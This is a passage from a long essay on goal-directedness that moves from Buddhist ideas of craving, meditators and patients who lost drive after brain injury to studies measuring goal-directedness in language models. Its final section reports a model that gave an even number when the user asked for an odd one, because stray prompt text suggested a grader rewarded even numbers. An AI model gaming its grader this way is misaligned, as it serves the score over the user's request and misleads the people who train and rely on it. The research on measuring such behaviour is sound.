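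In these stories, the unpleasant motive had helped drive what each man did. If other motives had been ready to replace it, neither man should have lost his sense of direction. But motivation returned in another form, which suggests that losing a powerful motive needn't make someone permanently passive.

The first man's idle years were a good opportunity to test whether reasoning and planning can survive the long-term loss of much of a person's drive, but nobody seems to have tested him. Intact reasoning and planning still wouldn't show that a person can finish long projects without drive, because he apparently didn't attempt any.

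Martin describes a comparable return among the few participants who moved beyond Location 4, some of whom regained a limited range of emotions that felt impersonal. They might say that love had come back, but then describe something most people wouldn't call love. Martin also noticed that people in Location 4 and beyond tend to want to be alone to go further along the continuum. Someone who arranges their life around reaching the next stage still has a goal, even if they report no sense of choosing it.

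### Thirst and the wish to act

Buddhists have long had to explain how people who have given up craving can still do things. The early texts call craving *tanha*, literally "thirst". They use *chanda* for a wish or intention to do something, and list it among the qualities that help a meditator succeed.

In one discourse, a Brahmin objects that nobody could use desire to get rid of desire. The monk Ananda asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that wish ended when he arrived. The Brahmin says yes to both. Ananda says the wish for awakening ends in the same way, when a person awakens.

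The word for desire in this conversation is *chanda*, which also appears in *kamacchanda*, the usual term for sensual desire. So the texts don't consistently use different words for good and bad motives. The story about the park suggests a more useful distinction. A wish to go somewhere ends on arrival, whereas thirst in the Buddhist sense comes back however much a person gets.

This account describes people who are as goal-directed as before but whose goals come to an end. It predicts quiet periods, when they have finished one thing and nothing else needs their attention. The Buddha is said to have had one. According to tradition, he was at first inclined not to teach after his awakening, because he thought people wouldn't understand. After the god Brahma pleaded with him, he looked at the world with compassion and went on to teach for 45 years. This is legend and can't serve as evidence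 about real people. But the figure it describes kept teaching for decades once someone else had persuaded him to start, and that persistence would make him strongly goal-directed in Soares's sense.

The man who didn't know how to decide what to do next is harder to explain. If the wish to act is separate from craving, it should have survived the loss of craving. Either he had lost some of both, or craving had supplied so much of his motivation that little else had ever developed.

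### A motive that argues with the facts

Sotala's 2020 series proposes that craving uses the same process the brain uses to move the body. In the theory it builds on, the brain predicts a result and then moves the body to make the prediction true. To lift an arm, for example, the brain predicts that the arm is up. On this account, craving inserts a prediction such as "I am not in pain" into the brain's picture of the world and keeps it there while the senses still signal pain.

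Sotala compares conflicting cravings to an experiment in which one eye sees a face and the other sees a house. Apart from brief blends, people see the face, then the house, then the face again, because each interpretation leaves one eye's signals unexplained. Similarly, someone who has broken a promise to a friend may have one craving not to feel guilty and another for nobody to be angry. Confessing would relieve the guilt but risk angering the friend, so the person keeps going back and forth. On Sotala's account, suffering signals a conflict between what a person craves and what they are experiencing or expect.

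With his other kind of motivation, a person doesn't insist on anything, but weighs guilt against the friend's anger and picks the better option. Someone who dreads the dentist can go as soon as a tooth hurts, because the thought of the drill is unpleasant but doesn't have to be pushed away. Craving, by contrast, mostly tracks feelings rather than outcomes. A person driven by it may reject a plan that would reduce their risk of death simply because it involves thinking about death.

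Sotala acknowledges that refusing to accept the facts can sometimes help. Suppose a trapped climber's best plan gives a 10% chance of survival. A calm climber might take it, while one with a strong craving to live might refuse and keep looking. If searching uses up the time needed for the first plan but might reveal another with a 30% chance of survival, it is the better choice when the probability of finding that second plan is above one in three. A climber without craving could make the same calculation, but might stop looking too early if nothing made the 10% feel intolerable.

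Pain has a similar use. Sotala reports that some expert meditators have ignored severe pain that should have sent them to a doctor. They presumably still wanted to be healthy, but pain no longer prompted them to act on that goal and they had put nothing in its place, so they were less distressed but worse at looking after themselves.

Sotala once spent a few hours in a state that seemed free of craving, and tested it by standing under the coldest shower he could get. He gasped, his heart raced and the water forced him to his knees, but he doesn't recall minding. Then he thought that staying too long might be unhealthy, and he got out. He warns that he may be misremembering. If he isn't, a thought about his health was enough to make him act without any felt urge to escape. This is a small example, since leaving a shower takes one decision and no persistence.

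### One kind of motivation or two

One reader of the series objected that seeing a face and a house in turn isn't painful, so the comparison can't explain why craving hurts. Sotala agreed and said he had since thought of a better explanation.

Another reader argued for the simpler view that craving is just ordinary motivation that is too strong. On this view, dread of the dentist competes with the wish for healthy teeth and the stronger one wins, so the brain must be able to measure both on the same scale.

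The prediction-error formula shows how a strong motive could stop someone from thinking clearly even if the brain has no separate system for craving. Suppose a man expects a promotion that is worth 10 to him, then learns that a colleague will probably get it, which leaves him with prospects worth 2. If no reward arrives and γ is 1, his error when he accepts the news is 2 − 10 = −8. If his brain treats that error as a punishment for the thought that led to it, he will tend to avoid the thought, even though accepting the news doesn't change his chances. If his prospects had been worth only 1 and fell to 0.5, the error would be −0.5 and he would have little reluctance to accept the news.

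Sotala conceded that craving and the other kind of motivation might differ only in degree. They feel different in kind to him, but he doesn't regard that as strong evidence about how the brain works. He wondered whether craving might correspond to learned habits, and the other kind to planning with a model of the world. Brain research gives this idea limited support. In 2011, Daw and colleagues found signs of both habit-based and planning-based evaluation mixed in the same brain areas, including one that earlier researchers had linked mainly with habit.

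The two views make different predictions about strong motives that a person endorses, such as a mother's wish to protect her child. If craving is only excess strength, a practice that reduces craving should weaken this wish, and she should put less effort into protecting the child. If craving is a separate process, she should put in as much effort as before but be less frantic about it. Martin's participants typically kept their commitments, which fits the second prediction, but he didn't measure how much effort they put in.

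Sotala suspects that people evolved to have craving, even though it distorts their thinking, because it helps them deal with others. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and one of them plainly can't bear to accept less than $70. A reasonable opponent will take the remaining $30. If the stubborn person learned to accept any outcome calmly, opponents would have less reason to give way. Someone who has lost craving might think more clearly and still get worse deals, and a colleague could observe that without asking about feelings.

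If Sotala is right, losing craving also doesn't determine what a person does with their remaining motives. One reader objected that the method would work just as well for a murderer, who could suffer less and go on killing. Sotala agreed, and added that samurai are said to have meditated to fight better and fear death less. He thinks this is likely one reason Buddhist traditions teach morality alongside meditation. The same reader worried that someone at peace with themselves would lose the desire to improve. Sotala thought that could happen, though his own practice seemed to have made it easier to change his values.

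### How a Buddha could act

A Buddha is the extreme case, a person with no craving left. In 2011, the philosopher Bronwyn Finnigan asked how a Buddha could act without ordinary desire. Actions normally need a motive as well as a belief about what will happen. A Buddha may know that a certain talk would relieve a student's suffering, but that knowledge alone doesn't explain why the Buddha gives the talk.

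One answer is that a Buddha still wants things, but only out of compassion. This makes the Buddha's behaviour easy to understand, since teaching, travelling and settling quarrels all serve one aim. But it also means a Buddha isn't free of desire, so a defender has to say how compassion differs from craving. Both keep a person trying after setbacks, so the difference would have to be something like the absence of distress when the attempt fails.

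Another answer is that a Buddha acts without present desire, from the momentum of vows made before awakening, as a potter's wheel keeps turning after the potter lets go. But a good teacher says different things to different students, and a turning wheel can't adjust like that. If the vow includes the ability to respond to each new student, it works as a present goal even though it was made before awakening.

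A Buddha might also respond to suffering directly, as a skilled driver brakes for a child without first wanting to brake. This account fits how many experts describe their best work, and how some of Martin's participants describe their whole lives. It explains quick responses better than long projects. Founding a monastery takes years of steps, such as buying timber, that don't respond to anyone's immediate suffering. The skill must also be directed at something, or it wouldn't explain why a Buddha consistently helps people rather than harming them.

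The remaining possibility is that a Buddha doesn't act, and that things other people find helpful merely happen around him. This avoids the need for a motive, but makes it hard to admire a Buddha's kindness or learn from his choices.

Only the last answer and the simplest form of the vow describe an agent with little or no goal-directedness, and these least resemble the people in the interviews. Martin's executive had to respond to new problems on every board he sat on. If Byrnes is right, the executive's feeling that he made no decisions isn't evidence that he lacked goals.

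### Care as the source of intelligence

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, go further and make concern part of intelligence. They define stress as the gap between how things are and what would be best for an agent, care as concern for closing that gap, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue ways to close it. An agent's level of intelligence then depends largely on the scale of what it can care about. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, while people can work towards goals that won't be reached in their lifetimes.

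Doctor and colleagues argue that caring about others extends this range. An agent already has ways of detecting and reducing its own stress, and it can use them to respond to the stress of others too. Their biological example is a group of cells joined by tiny channels. When one cell is injured, calcium can pass directly into its neighbours. Nothing marks the calcium as coming from another cell, so the neighbours respond as if they had been injured themselves. In Buddhist thought, the widest possible form of this care is that of the *bodhisattva*, who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all beings. Doctor and colleagues propose the vow as a design principle for AI as well as for people.

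If they are right, an agent without any concern would be stunted, because it would have no problems to solve. But this follows largely from their definitions, which would also make Shah's twitching machine unintelligent. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether people who care more become better at solving problems.

The scale of a goal is also different from skill in pursuing it. A chess program can beat every human player although its goal is limited to winning a board game, and many people who devote themselves to world peace make little progress. Caring about others may well lead a person to learn more about them, since it is hard to help someone without understanding their situation. But a con artist also studies people closely, with no wish to relieve their stress.

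The interviews partly test whether intelligence depends on care. People in Location 3 reported constant compassion, and those in Location 4 reported no emotion, yet some of the latter did demanding jobs well. So people don't seem to need a feeling of care to think well. This doesn't refute Doctor and colleagues, who define care by what an agent spends energy on rather than what it feels. A better test would be whether people in Location 4 work for a narrower range of things than before. Their forgotten appointments could be an early sign of this, if people more easily forget appointments that no longer worry them. A researcher could check whether they forget other people's needs as often as their own.

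Doctor and colleagues translate *duhkha*, the Buddhist term for suffering, as stress. This creates a difficulty, because a person can stop suffering without closing the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be. A man who wrote about his second ten-day retreat describes a calm so deep that nothing seemed to need changing. Images of all his friends dying horribly came to mind, and he felt no urge to prevent it. After the retreat he still wanted to free others from suffering, but he was less attached to that aim. His concern for other people had apparently survived a period in which it did not motivate him. If the calm had been permanent, his friends would have had good reason to wonder whether he would still help them.

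### What observers would have to record

On most of these accounts, people who lose craving will still pursue goals, but with less distress or different aims. The cases of lost motivation show that this isn't guaranteed. Because advanced practitioners can be wrong about themselves, a researcher would need other people's observations to tell which of these outcomes has occurred.

| What has changed | Starting projects unprompted | Returning after setbacks | Signs of distress that others see |
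|---|---|---|---|
| Only the distress | As before | As before | Fewer |
| The goals | As before, but different projects | As before for new goals, less for old ones | More or fewer |
| Goal-directedness itself | Less | Less | More or fewer |
| Only what people say | As before | As before | As before |

Such a study would have to begin before the change. That may be practical, because Martin reports that people in a later phase of his research underwent the change during a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to that programme or to another course of the same length. At the start, each volunteer would list the projects they cared about and name a partner and a colleague for the researchers to question separately. Over the next few years, these observers would record which projects the volunteer dropped or began, and what the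 volunteer did when something went wrong. Sleep and cortisol measurements would help show whether volunteers who seemed calm were also physically calm.

The observers would also need to note who started each project, because an executive whose secretary arranges every meeting may look as driven as ever. The researchers could follow such people when they retire or take a long leave and have no employer to answer to. If they find new work and stick with it through setbacks, they still have drive, even if they say their craving has ended. If they do little on their own but work well whenever someone asks, other people had probably been supplying the drive.

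Habitual behaviour could look goal-directed, so the researchers should also watch what happens when an outcome stops being worth having. Suppose a volunteer visits an elderly neighbour every Thursday, and the neighbour moves in with her daughter. A volunteer who visited out of concern will telephone her or visit her new home, while one who visited out of habit may go to the old address the following Thursday or stop visiting.

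## People who lose drive through brain injury

Some people lose their drive after a small stroke or carbon monoxide poisoning. A once busy person may begin to spend whole days in a chair, doing nothing and not minding. Neurologists call this *auto-activation deficit*, athymhormia or psychic akinesia. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum and the globus pallidus, which receives signals from the striatum. These patients are a useful comparison for meditators because they didn't choose the change and seem to have lost much more than craving.

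### Waiting for a light

*Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (Laplane and colleagues, 1981) describes a young man who developed brain damage after a wasp sting. A later account by Laplane and Dubois, which Bernard Baars quotes in *Empty mind* (2002), adds that he had been an active businessman. After the injury he did almost nothing all day and took no interest in anybody, but he could still play high-level bridge when someone prompted him.

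Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth, and explained that he was waiting for a light. A third stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to start mowing. He began as soon as his son told him to move.

Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a village bench one morning and found her still there after sunset. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella and burned badly because she didn't follow the shade as it moved. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes what seems to be the same woman and reports that she had felt the heat.

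These patients typically say that their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them. But some have compulsions. One of Laplane's patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. So the injury can remove nearly all of a person's ordinary motives yet leave or create a pointless one.

### The professor and the salesman

Habib followed a 60-year-old university professor for more than seven years after small strokes in the caudate, part of the striatum, on both sides of his brain. Before the strokes he sometimes started work at 3 a.m., and he gardened, read and loved good food. Afterwards he had to force himself out of bed and ate only on principle. "I do things just because I ought to," he said. He did some teaching, by routine, and went to board meetings but never spoke first. At appointments he sat in silence until the neurologist asked a question, then gave a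 short, sensible answer. He never seemed bored, anxious or depressed.

The professor's memory was intact and his general intellect still high. His drive had clearly fallen, other people had seen the change, and a neurologist had tested his thinking. No study of meditators has all of this evidence for one person.

But the professor did very badly on one test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In it, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the correct rule from being told only whether each choice is right or wrong. He hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, also scored below normal on this test and on one that requires people to suppress an automatic response, but his other results were normal.

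Psychologists use these tests to measure *executive function*, which includes planning, switching between tasks and holding back habits. Most intelligence tests present one clear question at a time. According to Scientific American, patients with auto-activation deficit pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. In card sorting, by contrast, the patient has to think of a possible rule, try it and drop it if it fails. The professor may have lost some ability to reason, or he may have kept it but felt no push to make another guess. Either way, a normal IQ score could overstate how well he would handle a problem that nobody had broken into questions for him.

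One patient in Habib's review is harder to explain this way. A 58-year-old travelling salesman had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia back to the frontal cortex. He lost his drive, and at first his memory and abstract reasoning were also poor. Those problems gradually disappeared over the following year, but his drive did not return. He stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get up, and stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement ended.

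### When drive comes back first

If lack of drive caused the poor executive scores, those scores should improve when drive returns. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose recovery makes it possible to check this. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. He woke from a coma with no initiative and an empty mind. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began choosing films to watch, went shopping regularly and reported having dreams again.

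| Test | 15 months | 36 months | Typical healthy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning puzzles | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Words recalled without hints | 15 | 13 | 39 |
| Words recalled in total, including with hints | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Rules found in card sorting | 2 | 3 | 5 |

LD solved visual puzzles about as well as most people while his drive was still very low. With hints, he also recalled most of the words he had missed, so he had learned them. But his unaided recall was no better after his drive had largely returned, and he still needed other people's help to plan anything complicated. His executive problems therefore seem to have come from separate damage rather than a lack of effort.

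People with auto-activation deficit often have impaired executive function, but the loss of drive doesn't seem to require it. Riveros and colleagues cite one patient with damage to the lower part of the pallidum who lost drive without any executive problems, and another with damage to the upper part who had executive problems without losing drive. Motivation and planning depend on separate loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, but these run so close together that one injury often harms both. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient with both problems. The evidence that drive can be lost on its own comes from a handful of patients, and doctors are more likely to publish a striking contrast than an ordinary mixture of symptoms.

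### Squeezing for money

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested whether these patients can't exert themselves or just don't do so for a reward. The study compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in the striatum and often causes apathy, so those effects alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

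In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, people could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. Sensors also measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises slightly when emotion makes people sweat.

The two groups did not differ in how their grip responded to instructions, or in how their skin responded to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed about as hard for a small sum as for a large one, while the Parkinson's patients adjusted their force to the sum at stake. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the injury disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

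Healthy people make this adjustment readily. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026), the grip force of 29 people varied strongly with the money they could win or lose. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues found in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007) that people squeeze harder for more money even when they can't report how much is at stake.

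The patients behaved much like the imaginary agent that still values a reward at 3 but feels only a tenth of its pull. The experiment separates valuing from acting more directly than any of the brain scans of meditators, because it measured both in the same people. But it compared the patients with people who had Parkinson's, not with healthy people, so both groups may have had weak skin responses. With 13 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation. Skin responses to large sums may also reflect patients noticing the money rather than wanting it.

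### What low drive does to learning

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. His IQ was normal. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system. He spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

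KD played a game in which a light turned from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target when it turned green. The prize shrank quickly with delay. Under the game's formula, an eye movement 63 milliseconds after green earned about 80 pence, and one 280 milliseconds after green earned about 9 pence. Moving before green cost 10 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so he could win a large prize only by guessing when the light would turn green.

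The 19 healthy volunteers moved early on 42% of trials, and half of these moves succeeded. They also guessed more often as the session went on. KD moved early on only 8% of trials and showed no sign of learning that guessing helped. Someone who rarely tries something has little chance to discover that it works, so low drive can limit what people learn even if their reasoning is sound.

An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, KD's early movements rose from 14% in the first 100 trials to 43% in the last, and he won more money. He later became less apathetic and more sociable on a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors directly. Six volunteers who repeated the game without levodopa barely changed, but they had already learned to guess and KD hadn't, so practice may explain part of his improvement, as may knowing that he was taking a drug.

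Animal experiments show how far learning can be separated from seeking. Richard Palmiter and colleagues engineered mice that can't make dopamine. Unless researchers give them levodopa, these mice starve within weeks of birth, even with food beside them. In a 2005 experiment, Palmiter's group gave some of the mice caffeine, which made them active without restoring dopamine, and trained them in a simple maze with food in one arm. The mice learned where the food was, but showed this only once levodopa had restored their dopamine. They had still experienced wanting before the experiment, because the regular levodopa that kept them alive had also given them hours of ordinary wanting as they grew up. Finding food in a maze is also much simpler than general cognition.

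### Apathy in Parkinson's disease

Strokes in the specific places that eliminate drive are rare, but milder apathy is common. *Neurocognitive Psychiatric and Neuropsychological Alterations in Parkinson's Disease* (2023) reports apathy in about a third of people with Parkinson's disease and treats it as independent of depression.

Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, offered patients between 1 and 15 pence to squeeze a grip at between 10% and 80% of their maximum strength. Patients could accept each offer or refuse it and wait. When patients were on their usual medication, the 21 who were apathetic had an acceptance rate 10 percentage points lower than the 18 who weren't, and 15 points lower than healthy people. The apathetic patients mainly refused small rewards. Dopamine medication instead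 made patients more willing to work hard for a large reward, whether or not they were apathetic. So apathy in Parkinson's disease isn't simply a shortage of dopamine.

*Putaminal dopamine modulates movement motivation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) complicates this result. Patients squeezed less hard than healthy people, especially for small sums, and weak effort was also most strongly linked to lost dopamine terminals in the putamen when the sums were small. In Le Heron and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, dopamine medication mattered most for large rewards. The results may differ because one study measured how hard people squeezed and the other measured which offers they accepted, or because a dose of medication doesn't simply undo years of degeneration.

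Le Heron and colleagues also tested cognition in the same people. The apathetic patients averaged 89.4 out of 100 on a general screening test and the others 93.5, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The apathetic patients scored slightly higher on a test of holding digits in mind (17.9 against 16.7). Lower drive therefore didn't come with a clear loss of ability, though the screening result doesn't rule out a small one. Drive and ability may also decline together later, as the disease damages more of the brain. The 2023 review reports that apathetic patients are more likely to develop dementia.

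### When somebody else supplies the goal

People with auto-activation deficit can often do what they did before their injury if someone else gives them a goal. If skill and wanting can separate, as Christiano holds, we would expect to find people like this. AI models that act only when prompted raise a similar question about whether skill can exist without wanting.

The person who does the prompting may contribute a great deal. Mr. M, the man in Scientific American's title, had two brain tumours, and his family had to tell him when to eat, dress and shower. They had to notice what needed doing, choose when to tell him and check that he had done it. Even a bridge game provides many prompts, because the other players wait for each card. Prompting doesn't always work. *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) describes the loss of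 self-driven behaviour as only partially reversible, and Habib notes that some patients don't respond properly even when someone prompts them.

The salesman is the strongest case against the claim that capability requires goal-directedness, because his reasoning recovered but he still pursued almost no goals of his own. A defender of the claim could reply that he was goal-directed while he worked on the examiner's questions. His case doesn't count against Soares's narrower claim about long-horizon tasks, since he had lost all concern for his business, just as KD had failed to find work or claim benefits. The professor kept up some teaching, but he described it as routine, and he had decades of experience to rely on.

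All of these people had also acquired their abilities before they were injured. The professor became an expert during years of getting up before dawn to work. His case can show that knowledge outlasts drive, but not that anyone could acquire it without drive.

The patients can describe themselves much as people at the far end of Martin's continuum do, but the two groups behave differently. Meditators arrange retreats, keep jobs and practise for years without anyone telling them to. Many of the people who solved anagrams after a short meditation will have decided for themselves what to do next. Martin's executive did his job at board meetings, while Habib's professor attended them but waited for someone to ask him a question.

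## Goal-directedness and capability in AI systems

A chatbot resembles Habib's professor in that it does nothing until somebody asks it a question. But the professor learned his subject over decades of wanting things, whereas a language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, which requires no goal in the outside world. A machine is therefore more likely than a person to have become competent without ever having had drive.

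Companies then usually train their models further with reinforcement learning, on tasks such as maths and programming, which may make the models goal-directed. Researchers can't tell whether a model has an inner drive like a person's, so they measure its behaviour. Most study *assigned* goals, which come from the model's instructions. A few look for goals of the model's *own*, which would influence its behaviour even when nobody had asked it to pursue them, or when people had asked for the opposite. If a model works hard at an assigned goal, that is only weak evidence that it has goals of its own.

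### Separating effort from ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. To tell these apart, Everitt and colleagues test a model on each part of a task separately, and use the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole task. They then calculate:

GD = (actual − random) / (best possible with the agent's abilities − random)

"Actual" is the model's average score, and "random" is the average score from choosing actions at random. A model that fully uses its abilities has a GD of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a GD of 0.

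Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model builds a 17 cm tower. If it was capable of building an 18 cm tower, its goal-directedness (GD) is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. If it was capable of 19 cm, its GD is 0.5. The more capable model scores lower for the same tower because it left more of its ability unused.

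The model has to measure the blocks, and each reading is typically off by about 10%. If one block is 8 cm high and another 8.5 cm, a single reading of each will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each reduces this to about 4%. Careful measurement is easy but tedious, which makes it a good test of effort.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
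| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Choose such towers and build them, despite random moves and distracting Wikipedia text |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first |

Everitt and colleagues ran these tasks in March and April 2025 on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them.

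The models' goal-directedness did not always match their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task, but only about as many as their abilities predicted, so they had high goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model, although all the tasks involved blocks.

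The researchers also tried changing the model's motivation. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when its instructions included "really go for it", though still not as tall as its abilities allowed. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. This is the closest the experiments come to reducing drive in a machine, but the model may have treated the discouraging words as permission to do a rough job, which is different from lacking drive.

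The GD score depends on an accurate estimate of ability. If a model also makes little effort on the separate parts, the researchers will underestimate what it can do. In the example, a model that could have built a 19 cm tower might perform on the separate parts as if its limit were 17.5 cm. Its GD would then be 0.8 when it should be 0.5. A low score can also be misleading. On three of the tasks, the researchers had to tell the models that their first idea might not be the best one. A model that stops early may not realise that continuing could improve its result. The professor's card-sorting score was ambiguous in a similar way.

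These models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how goal-directed current models are. The tasks were also short, usually about a hundred steps or fewer. Over longer periods, a model may start out pursuing its goal and gradually stray from it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues call this goal drift. A model that scores well on the block tasks can still be prone to it.

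### Which goal is the agent pursuing?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise an earlier method, which measures how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Since no route leads to cheese, a mouse that desperately wants some does no better or worse than one that wanders at random.

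Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could deal with cases like this, because it takes into account what the agent can achieve. In the empty maze, the best possible score equals the random score, so GD is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This makes sense because the maze gives no information about what the mouse wants.

Their objection about how to specify the goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Whether behaviour counts as careless depends on which goal we assume. Suppose a model takes 5 readings and builds a 17 cm tower, when 50 readings would have given it 18 cm. If only height matters, it should have kept measuring. But suppose the model also aims to finish quickly, so that its score is the tower's height in centimetres minus 0.05 for each reading. Stopping early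 then scores 17 − 0.25 = 16.75, and continuing scores 18 − 2.5 = 15.5, so the model was right to stop. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement.

The problem is harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that heads away from it may have a poor sense of smell or be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, an observer must model what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

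Researchers can still use the block experiments to compare how well different models pursue a goal, because they chose the goal and stated it in the instructions. The objection is more serious for anyone trying to discover a model's own goals, because the result may depend on which goals they thought to look for.

### Mistakes that fit a faulty map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be trying but have a wrong idea of where things are. Looking inside the model might help distinguish these two cases.

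Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The researchers then compared the model's wrong moves with these maps and found that, on average, 57.9% would have been right if the maps had been accurate. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

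That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a faulty map will make some wrong moves look correct by chance. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, "up" and "right" are both correct, so a goal placed at random would make any given move correct about half the time. In mazes, where chance matches are rarer, the maps accounted for only 37% of the wrong moves. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed maps did (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probes probably missed information that the model was using. When the researchers altered the model's activity at the places where the probes had read it, its moves didn't change unless they altered every layer at once. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about the goal, but not yet how that information guides its moves.

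The same study found a possible motive nobody had assigned. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from text about games that keys help players make progress. Going for the key looks more like a habit than a goal, since a goal-directed agent would ignore a key that opens nothing.

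### Longer tasks

If Soares is right that long tasks require an agent to keep returning to its target, AI systems should be becoming more goal-directed, because they can do much longer tasks than before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used measure called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

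The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models are improving rapidly at tasks relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Both studies come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The newer one adds tasks that take people far longer and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

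A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean more persistence, because it could also come from greater skill. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a task, and any mistake makes it fail. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If it makes only a tenth as many mistakes, it can complete a task of about 690 steps equally often. The same would be true if it still made a mistake on 1% of steps but recovered from nine in ten of them. Only the second change makes the model better at dealing with setbacks. To separate skill from persistence, researchers could introduce the same obstacles into every model's work and record which models find a way past them.

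These results also concern assigned goals, since METR chooses the tasks. Models are weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures don't show whether the models would choose any projects for themselves.

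### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, or another model that rates its answers. It is supposed to reward what the developers want, but a model could learn to aim for a high score instead. A *reward-seeking* model has some idea of what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match.

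*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

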